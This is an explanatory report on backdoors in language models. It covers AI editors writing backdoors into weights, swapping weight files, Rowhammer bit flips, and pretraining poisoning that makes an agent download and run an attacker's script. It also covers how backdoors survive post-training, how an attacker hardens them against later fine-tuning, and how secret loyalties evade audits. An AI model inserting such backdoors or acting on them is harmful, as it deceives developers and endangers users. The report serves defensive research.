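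According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at MIT introduced the term *weight-space programming* in a blog post on 2 November 2026. It means giving a general-purpose language model another network's weights and a request in plain language, then having the model write new weights without a training algorithm. In one of the team's results, reported in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), an AI editor raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total. The paper cautions that the editor may have found this change by trial and error rather than by understanding the weights.

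Within weeks, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* whether AI editors could insert a backdoor. They also compared the results with poisoned fine-tuning of the same models, so their study is an unusually direct test of two of the three routes.

The three target models were a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, a larger one that classifies photographs (ResNet-18), and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 494 million weights. The AI editor received the target's weights and a description of the backdoor, and for the language model it could also look at the vocabulary. It had no examples of the task and could not run the target model, calculate gradients or see how its edit had performed.

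The language model sorted news articles into four categories, and the backdoor was meant to make it label any article containing the trigger as sports. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on 7,600 articles and attack success on 1,710 non-sports articles with the trigger added. The editor in the table below is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. "False sports labels" are the share of non-sports articles without the trigger that the model labeled as sports. All figures are percentages.

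| Starting model and attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success | False sports labels | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned, then poisoned fine-tuning | 94.79 | 94.02 | 100 | 1.25 | 99.84 |
| Fully fine-tuned, then direct editing | 94.79 | 94.50 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Tuned with LoRA, then poisoned fine-tuning | 95.35 | 94.86 | 100 | 0.38 | 96.66 |
| Tuned with LoRA, then direct editing | 95.35 | 95.16 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
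| Not tuned for the task, then direct editing | 72.70 | 73.40 | 100 | 1.55 | 0.07 |

Both methods produced a backdoor that worked every time. Direct editing kept slightly more of the ordinary accuracy, but the difference of 0.48 percentage points in the first pair is about 36 articles out of 7,600. With one model for each method, that difference is too small to rank them.

The last column shows the largest difference, but the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed the model. Fine-tuning adjusts nearly every weight by a tiny amount. The count also doesn't measure the computing resources used. Wang, Lu and Li recorded how much memory fine-tuning used but had no matching figure for the AI editor, so they don't claim that editing used fewer resources overall.

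On the digit network, GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six weights to reach 100%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. On the photo classifier, it also reached 100%, compared with 94.6% for poisoned fine-tuning. The classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

The other four AI editors did much worse on the harder targets. The next table gives each editor's attack success, with the edited model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

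| AI editor | Digits | Photographs | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 (94.99) | 100 (90.53) | 100 (94.50) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 (94.99) | 100 (83.54) | 0.88 (94.45) |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 (94.99) | 100 (85.83) | 0.94 (80.73) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 (94.99) | 100 (69.47) | 3.45 (75.52) |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 (94.99) | 1.29 (91.60) | 0.99 (94.75) |

Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. The language model already labeled 0.94% of the triggered articles as sports before any editing. Compared with that baseline, three of the other editors had essentially no effect and DeepSeek had very little. Smaller edits weren't always less damaging. Of the four editors that succeeded on photographs, DeepSeek changed the fewest weights but did the most damage.

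The experiment doesn't establish how often a request for a backdoor would succeed, because Wang, Lu and Li have no complete record of failed or refused attempts. The models are small, and even the language model only had to choose among four labels, not write text. The trigger was always at the end of the article, just before a fixed piece of text, so the backdoor may depend on that position. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a later study of AI-written backdoors, points out that in this kind of test, a high success rate with the exact trigger can hide the fact that similar inputs also set off the backdoor.

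Other results from the same month are mixed. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) extended AI-written backdoors to models that handle both images and text. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that harmless edits could match fine-tuning on six tasks but stopped working when the prompt's wording changed.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested AI editors on 42 tasks in *WeightBench* and concluded that they "cannot yet patch language models". On the 13 tasks that involved repairing networks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 out of 1, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 on the nine it attempted. No editor came close to matching a repair that used gradients. These results don't contradict the one with GPT-6 Astra, because Marasini and colleagues didn't test that model and because repairing a faulty ability without harming others is harder than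 forcing one label. Some scores may rise, since runs that the benchmark's monitoring flagged count as zero until somebody reviews them.

Both studies barred the editor from freely running the target model, to test what it could do from the weights alone. A real attacker with the weight file could let an AI editor run the model, calculate gradients and try again, or have it set up an ordinary fine-tuning run. The more important change may be in who can attempt an attack, since an intruder or a junior employee could now describe a backdoor in a sentence and leave the mathematics to an AI model.

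### What write access costs

BadEdit took two minutes and 15 examples, and DualEdit took about one minute. The harder part of direct editing is getting permission, or stolen credentials, to change a file that other people will use. Jiang and colleagues note that their method can't edit models that a company offers only through an interface.

Someone who publishes an open model already has write access, because anyone can change their own copy. But they gain little by editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a small open model can cost less than $10, as estimated in the previous section, and can teach more complicated behaviour. With either method, the publisher's main difficulty is persuading people to download the model.

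To edit a closed model, the attacker has to break into the developer's systems or already work there. They need to read the weights to calculate the change, then write the new weights to the copy that the developer will deploy. The change itself can be tiny. A rank-one edit to the matrix in the earlier example, with 4,096 rows and columns, consists of two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total, or about 16 kilobytes. Calculating those numbers is harder because methods like ROME have to run the model. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. An intruder would have to use that much of the developer's hardware without anyone asking why, or copy the weights and do the work elsewhere.

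### Swapping the whole model

An attacker who has copied the weights and can also write to the file may see little reason to make only a small edit. In a model swap, they fine-tune the stolen copy on their own hardware for as long as they like, testing it and discarding failures before they replace the real file. They can alter the model as freely as someone who publishes a malicious model of their own, but theirs reaches the users of a large developer.

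The substitute model can have any behaviour that training can produce, including broad behaviour that nobody knows how to create by calculating changes to the weights. If the attacker swaps the models after the developer's final tests, the developer has tested a different model from the one in use. Post-training is also over by then, so a backdoor in the substitute doesn't have to survive it. For someone who poisons pretraining data, whether the backdoor will survive post-training is the main uncertainty.

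A small edit isn't necessarily harder to discover. If the developer compares the file's cryptographic hash with that of a trusted copy, changing one weight gives the attack away just as surely as changing all of them. If the developer makes no such comparison, a fine-tuned copy of the same model may behave so much like the original that users don't notice. (An edit can leave a recognisable pattern of its own: *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of a ROME edit to identify which layer somebody changed.)

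Swapping the weights has requirements that editing them does not. The attacker needs the original model or something very close to it, since an unrelated model would write differently and score differently on tests. They also need enough computing power to fine-tune it. Finally, they have to move a large file into a guarded network. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and a sudden transfer of that size could attract attention. An attacker who trained a LoRA adapter could bring in only the adapter and merge it with the weights on site. At the 0.78% ratio from the earlier example, the adapter would be about 16 gigabytes.

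Servers load the weights into memory when they start, so a new file has no effect until they reload it. Even then, the effect may not last, because the developer's next release replaces the tampered model with a clean one unless the attacker still has access and swaps that one too. Poisoned data, by contrast, can affect every model that the developer trains on it.

Some attacks change the weights only in the memory of a running server, leaving the file intact. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip, which can disturb the electrical charges that store bits in neighbouring rows and flip some of those bits. The attacker needs to run a program on the same hardware as the model, perhaps as another customer of the same cloud service, but doesn't need permission to write to the weight file. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping just the highest bit of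 the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Sabotage is therefore much easier than inserting a backdoor, which requires flipping particular bits without changing the rest. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, and reloading the file undoes the damage. A developer that runs its largest models on unshared machines also gives outsiders little chance to attack them this way.

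## What survives later training

Corruption in the training data or the weight file survives a reload, unlike a flipped bit in a server's memory, but every further round of training changes the weights and may weaken it. How much training remains depends on when the attacker acts. A backdoor from poisoned web pages has to survive the rest of pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, before the model reaches users. A backdoor that a contractor plants in the fine-tuning data mainly has to survive preference training and reinforcement learning. If an attacker edits or swaps the finished weight file, the model gets no further training until the developer's next update.

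That update removes the backdoor if the developer builds the next version from an earlier, clean checkpoint. If the developer starts from the tampered weights instead, the backdoor goes through another round of post-training, as it would in an open model that a company downloads and adapts.

### Why clean training weakens a backdoor

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they never directly teach the model to ignore it. They can still weaken a backdoor, because many of the same weights produce both the hidden behaviour and the ordinary behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one step of clean training like this:

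new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (b · c)

The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen response a high probability after the trigger. The learning rate is η, b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and c the gradient of the loss on the clean examples. The dot product b · c is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero if they are perpendicular.

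Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.05, which means the model gives the attacker's response a probability of about 95%. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a product of −0.2, each clean step raises the loss by 0.002. If the product stayed the same, 500 steps would raise the loss to 1.05 and cut the probability to 35%. In practice the product changes, so the formula can't predict a whole training run, but it suggests why some clean training weakens a backdoor much more than other clean training. Most web text has nothing to do with the backdoor, so the product should be close to zero. Examples that show the model a different response in similar situations should make the product negative.

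Souly and colleagues taught the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell only gradually from nearly 100%. In a related test, they trained a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining on five poisoned batches, then finished the original schedule with 995 clean ones. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before.

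Clean training also helped the attacker in one way. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. With clean training it soon stopped, so a tester would be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

The backdoor faded at different rates depending on how the poison was spread through the batches, with no simple pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had only three such runs and drew no conclusion about the cause.

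### From poisoned web text to a working agent

These tests stop before post-training, or imitate it with a small dataset. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, follows a backdoor from poisoned web text to a finished agent. The researchers trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from the FineWeb dataset, 0.1% of which were poison. At about 200 tokens per document, that is roughly 500,000 poisoned documents.

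The attacker in this experiment could add documents but knew nothing about the model's design, its later training or the format of its conversations. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The command is fixed, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same backdoor can serve different purposes.

All post-training was clean. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them terminal tasks, and went through the data five times. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches preferences from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable results.

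The experiments used two kinds of trigger. The *ordinary* trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The *rare* trigger was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The table shows success rates in percent for the more effective of two kinds of poison, averaged over three training runs. The first three result columns and the range show Pass@32 (at least one success in 32 attempts).

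| Model and trigger | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Range at the end | Pass@1 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, ordinary | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7B, ordinary | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, ordinary | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 |
| 0.6B, rare | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.0–3.6 | 0.1 |
| 1.7B, rare | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.3–9.4 | 0.4 |
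| 4B, rare | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 3.8–20.0 | 1.8 |

A backdoor planted only in pretraining data can reach a deployed agent. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning did much to remove it. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and clean models never produced the attacker's command.

The rare trigger looks less alarming when measured by Pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, which was only 1.8% in the largest model. If those successes were spread evenly over the prompts, about 44% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 attempts (Pass@32), but the measured figure is 10.5%. The trigger must therefore have worked repeatedly on some prompts and never on most. An attacker who can choose the situation, or try the trigger in many situations, could still exploit this.

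The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects different requests as well as different triggers. With the ordinary trigger, users asked for help setting up a system, a task where downloading and running a script is natural. With the rare trigger, they asked for unrelated file and log operations, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. The controls without a trigger also used other kinds of task, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% is due to the path and how much to the request around it.

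### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The researchers wrote the poison in two ways. *Demonstrations* were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the command. *Declarations* were technical documents, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. In the 4-billion-weight model at the end of training, declarations gave a Pass@32 of 92.7% with the ordinary trigger, and demonstrations gave 3.2%. On single attempts with that trigger, the figures were 50.9% and 0.1%. With the rare trigger, Pass@32 was 10.5% for declarations and 0.0% for demonstrations.

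Declarations survive post-training better than demonstrations, which is surprising because a demonstration looks much more like what the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying in a certain way, which post-training overwrites with thousands of clean conversations, while a declaration teaches something closer to a belief about the world. Clean post-training teaches the model how to use a terminal but never contradicts the belief, so the model can still act on it in a conversation format that the poison never used.

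The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. In the largest model, demonstrations with the ordinary trigger had a Pass@32 of 3.3% after fine-tuning and 3.2% at the end, so the later stages barely changed it. Declarations were already ahead before any post-training, averaging 30.2% against 0.0% for demonstrations, though individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The demonstrations may never have taught a behaviour that would carry over to the agent's format, leaving post-training little to erase. The declarations also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20, and the greater variety may have helped the model generalise.

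### Why 250 documents were not enough here

In the experiments on gibberish, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs covering both triggers and all three sizes, but none of the finished agents ever produced the command. The next table gives their other results at lower doses with the rare trigger, each from a single run, and a full-dose run for comparison.

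| Model | Tokens of training text | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1 |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6 |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8 |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4 |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8 |
| 4B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0 |

Reducing the poison rate to 0.01%, a tenth of the full dose, cut success in the 4-billion-weight model from 20.0% to 0.8% (8 of 1,000 test prompts). At 0.0005%, success was 1.4% (14 of 1,000), which the researchers put down to noise. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so a trace of the backdoor did survive, but it worked in about one in 1,400 individual attempts.

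The results for the 1.7-billion-weight model are harder to explain. It reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens, but averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many in 100 billion tokens. Either the extra clean text mattered a good deal or chance differences between runs are very large. Success also didn't always rise with model size, since the 4-billion-weight model had a far lower success rate with the same 50,000 documents. The results in this table are too inconsistent to establish a minimum dose.

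Counting documents exaggerates the contrast with the gibberish result, because the documents used there were about eight times as long as the declarations. 250 of those documents contain 420,000 tokens, close to the 500,000 in 2,500 declarations. But while that much text made a 13-billion-weight model produce obvious gibberish, a similar amount left the agent with a backdoor that almost never worked.

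There are two likely reasons, and the experiments can't separate them. First, the agent's behaviour is harder to learn than gibberish. Any random tokens count as gibberish, but the agent has to reproduce one exact address inside a working command, in a format it never saw in the poison. Second, the behaviour has to survive three more stages of training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured gibberish at the end of pretraining. Testing the agent's backdoor at that point would help, but the base model can't yet take part in a conversation, so a low score would be weak evidence about what it has learned.

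The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and on the training that follows. An attacker posting on the web would need about 380 million pages to place 500,000 declarations, if declarations got through the filters as often as the comments that Graf and colleagues studied. This estimate is rough because declarations differ from those comments, but it is 2,000 times the estimate for 250 documents.

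### When preference training switches a backdoor off

Concern about backdoors that outlast safety training goes back mainly to *Sleeper Agents*, a study that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in early 2024. They fine-tuned Claude-family models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing vulnerable code, and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. But the researchers had controlled the fine-tuning that created the backdoors, so the study didn't show that poisoned web pages could create such backdoors too.

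Later work found that safety training sometimes removes a backdoor, or seems to. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching their models to answer German questions in English. For the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero, with or without ordinary instruction tuning first. This is an easy case for the defender, because the researchers knew the hidden behaviour involved German and trained against it.

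Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used a more realistic pipeline. They fine-tuned four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they poisoned 90 of the refusals (2%), the models complied with over 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced this compliance to nearly zero, whether they used DPO or the older method that trains a reward model first. In the smallest model, clean DPO removed any measurable effect of even 180 poisoned examples.

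According to one paper, preference training had deactivated the backdoor without deleting it. The evidence comes from poisoning the preference stage as well. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoned refusals followed by clean training. Combining the two restored the backdoor in the larger models. With DPO, poisoning only the preference data, at 1.5% of the pairs, gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusals gave 100%.

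Sanderson and colleagues treat those two attacks as having the same total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is only about 23 examples. The reward-model result is better evidence that something remains in the weights, because neither half of the attack worked alone. But a clean stage in between can remove even that, since the backdoor did not return when the researchers put clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model. A backdoor they planted during DPO itself did last into the final stage.

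Clean DPO also had very different effects in the two studies, although both used safety preferences from the same public collection by Anthropic. It nearly eliminated a backdoor that switches off refusals, but only reduced the agent's command backdoor from 92.0% to 91.3% in the largest model. The training settings differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The difference would still make sense, because the gradients from safety preferences push the model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with terminal commands.

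An earlier pretraining experiment fits the same pattern. As Souly and colleagues report, Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a backdoor that made the model output gibberish persisted through fine-tuning and DPO, but one that removed refusals mostly did not. If post-training removes one kind of backdoor, developers should therefore be wary of assuming it removes others.

### Backdoors in a model that someone else adapts

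A publisher who releases a tampered open model can't control what adopters do to it, and some adopters train open models extensively. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues tested how well a backdoor survives a smaller version of this process.

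Researchers gave three open coding models a backdoor that leaks a user's credentials when a trigger appears in a file. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on software tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The backdoor's success rate started at 100%. After fine-tuning, it was 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and after reinforcement learning it was 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a one-point change is a single test.

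Here fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most, probably because it covered the same kind of work in which the backdoor operated. Reinforcement learning left what remained of it in place. Zhan and colleagues don't claim to know why. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning only adjusts actions the model takes. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model has no reason to issue the harmful command and so receives no penalty for it. Backdoors also survived a short round of reinforcement learning almost unchanged in experiments by Syros and colleagues.

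An attacker who expects further training can prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues gave the backdoored models extra training before release to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of ordinary software training. They used none of the developer's data, though they knew the type of task and the agent software. The backdoor's success rate after the developer's further training rose from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-weight model, from 8% to 36% in the largest model, and from 7% to 22% in the smallest.

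The attack badly damaged the largest model's ability to solve software problems. In a standard test, the model solved 101 of 300 problems before the tampering and 20 with the backdoor. The developer's training didn't repair the damage, so few companies would build a product on the model. The smaller models didn't have this problem, but they had solved almost nothing to begin with.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes another backdoor designed to last, even if the attacker doesn't know what the adopter will train the model to do. Developers use certain methods to stop a model from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones, and the paper reports that these methods also helped to preserve the backdoor.

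### Whether edited weights stay edited

Whether an edit survives later training matters to a publisher who edits an open model and to an intruder who can reach only an intermediate checkpoint. It may not matter to someone who edits the final file of a closed model.

Li and colleagues tested whether later training removes backdoors made with BadEdit, their method for calculating a backdoor from 15 examples. They fine-tuned the edited models on the full clean training set for the task that the backdoor affected. In GPT-2 XL, the attack still worked at least 99.9% of the time on both tasks. In the larger GPT-J, it worked 89% of the time on movie reviews and 85% on news articles. General instruction tuning on the Alpaca dataset barely affected a backdoor in factual statements, and reduced the success rate of one that turns opinions negative from about 97% to between 82% and 84%.

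The BadEdit paper compares its backdoors with ones inserted by ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 examples. Most of the fine-tuned backdoors lost much of their effect after clean training, and some disappeared. But 15 examples are too few for a fair test of fine-tuning, and several of these backdoors were weak from the start. The results suggest that BadEdit's backdoors can survive later training, but they don't show that edits generally last longer than fine-tuning.

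Edited facts have proved more fragile. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) examined 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions, in models with 1,000 inserted facts. MEMIT extends rank-one editing to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit is a newer method designed to disturb other knowledge less.

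| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning removed few of the edits in GPT-J but most of those in Llama 2. In GPT-2 XL, it removed most AlphaEdit edits, but slightly more MEMIT edits worked afterwards than before. Cheng and colleagues think some edits had been blocking others and fine-tuning stopped this. Llama 2 is the largest of the three models and kept the fewest edits after full fine-tuning, which conflicts with their claim that larger models retain edits better.

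Their measurements of the models' internal activity suggest why edits are vulnerable. An edit shifts that activity only slightly, mostly from the edited layers onward, while fine-tuning shifts it much more and in a nearly unrelated direction. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that in GPT-2 XL, facts inserted by ROME and MEMIT were the least likely of the edits tested to survive several kinds of fine-tuning, whereas facts learned in pretraining remained fairly stable. That stability would help explain why a rule stated in thousands of varied pretraining documents can last so well.

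BadEdit's better results may be consistent with this. It inserts one association, tied to a trigger that clean text almost never contains, and Cheng and colleagues generally found that more edits were lost when they had inserted more at once. Both groups found that a large majority of edits could survive in GPT-J. But Li and colleagues tested persistence only in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. Given the heavy losses in Llama 2, a backdoor edited into a newer model might not last as well.

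A defender who suspects that a model has been edited can remove more of the edits by fine-tuning only the edited layers. In Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, ordinary fine-tuning of every layer left 98% of the edits working, while fine-tuning only the edited layers left 66%. However, the model learned the new task less well, scoring 65 instead of 82. The defender also has to know which layers were edited, though fine-tuning only the unedited layers unexpectedly removed many edits too, leaving 72% working.

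### What remains untested at frontier scale

Hu and colleagues took models of up to 4 billion weights from poisoned pretraining through to reinforcement learning. The gibberish experiments used models of up to 13 billion weights but included no post-training at that size. A frontier model can have hundreds of times as many weights as the 4-billion-weight agent, and its developer may train it on more than a hundred times as much text.

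Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great at that scale, because success rose with model size at the full dose and showed no sign of levelling off. *Sleeper Agents* found a similar trend. However, Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend between 3 and 30 billion weights, and their largest model kept about as little of the original backdoor as their smallest. The agent study also trained all three model sizes on the same amounts of text and poison in its full-dose runs. A real developer would train a larger model on far more clean text, and the single runs at lower doses are too erratic to show what difference that makes.

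The later stages are also much bigger in practice. Reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks doesn't closely resemble the long runs that produce a commercial agent. Many developers also now add midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues didn't include this stage, and they say it is unknown how it would affect poison.

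Finally, they planted a fixed command, which leaves open whether a backdoor could last as well if the model had to adapt its actions, for example by writing a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. A secret loyalty would need even more flexibility because it would have to hold across many situations. Post-training might wear it away for that reason, or might fail to cover most of those situations.

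## How corruption can be found

A developer who can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor has to find it. An investigator can search the training data, study the finished model (how it behaves and what happens inside it as it runs), or examine the weight file. The most useful method depends on how the attacker corrupted the model.

| Where to look | Poisoned data | Tampered fine-tuning | Edited or swapped weights |
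|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, if the poison is recognisable | Only if the attack lies in the examples | No |
| Behaviour and internals | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the investigator tests the copy in use |
| Weight file, against a trusted copy | No | Only if nobody approved the run | Yes |

### Searching the training data

In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so a filter can stop such an attack without catching every document. If an attacker plants n documents, the filter leaves no more than 100 of them if it catches at least this share:

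1 − 100/n

The share is 60% for 250 planted documents, 99% for 10,000 and 99.9% for 100,000. An attacker who can easily plant more documents can therefore offset a better filter.

The filter will also flag clean documents. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would remove about 10 million clean documents from a corpus of 10 billion. A developer can probably spare a thousandth of the corpus, unless the losses fall mostly on one language or subject, but would struggle to investigate every flagged document. If the filter catches 9,900 of 10,000 planted documents, only about one flagged document in 1,000 is poisoned, so the developer could stop an attack without learning that it had happened.

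Banerjee and Aarne use similar arithmetic to argue that filters must be extremely accurate. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights that learns from 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant 250,000, still only 0.00029% of the training text. But that share is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. With this filter, the earlier estimate of 190,000 pages for a stranger leaving comments would rise to 190 million.

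Both calculations assume that the filter has the same independent chance of catching each document. Real poisoned documents are probably more alike. If an attacker writes thousands of them to one pattern, a filter may remove nearly all of them or almost none, depending on whether it detects the pattern.

The threshold also depends on the behaviour. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, the agent backdoor almost stopped working at a tenth of the full dose, so a filter that caught 90% of the poison might have been enough there.

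A language model can read the examples in smaller datasets. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts on behalf of a politician. Lamerton and Roger mixed them with ordinary conversations at three rates and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. At a poison rate of 12.5%, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of the three was.

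Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring identifies poison reliably, and that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. However, their figures measure how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned, not how much of the poison the monitor caught. The three samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so more than half of these probably didn't get the monitor's top rating. Two clean conversations in each sample did, which is a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In a dataset with 0.1% poison, only about one in 50 of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

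More carefully designed poison is harder to recognise, and in the Phantom Transfer experiments no screening method reliably made the data safe. Screening also requires access to the data. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues assume that defenders lack this access, because an attacker can delete the planted examples after training and an outside auditor may never receive the dataset. An auditor who has both the data and the model can use each to help interpret the other, as in the audits of fine-tuning jobs by Egler and colleagues.

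### Why capability tests miss a backdoor

Developers test every new model on benchmarks, but benchmark scores are averages over thousands of ordinary questions. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one question in a million. A benchmark of 10,000 questions then has about a 1% chance of containing it, and one extra wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. On three tests of common sense and science, the differences in accuracy were mostly near zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, they ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. TruthfulQA accuracy would still be a poor way to detect a backdoor, because it can shift in either direction and a defender can see the shift only by comparing the model with a version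 fine-tuned on clean data.

Ordinary users could also jailbreak the backdoored models, or talk them out of their refusals, much more easily. A red-teamer might therefore notice that something was wrong without finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues regard their backdoors as naive, and a more careful attacker would try to avoid this side effect.

### Auditing models with a secret loyalty

Besides running benchmarks, an auditor can question the model about what it might be hiding. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger studied how well this works on the first test models built to have a narrow secret loyalty.

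They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 invented conversations to make them loyal to one politician. The models were supposed to encourage users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. In new conversations of this kind, all three models did so about 70% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% in similar conversations that did not meet these conditions and at most 1% in those about a different politician.

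The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At each level they made 30 attempts with each of five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. The table shows the percentage of the 150 attempts at each level that revealed the loyalty. The last three columns are for 7-billion-weight models whose poisoned training data the researchers had diluted with ordinary conversations.

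| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | 12.5% poison | 6.25% poison | 3.125% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the activating conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the politician, but not the conditions | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Everything | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

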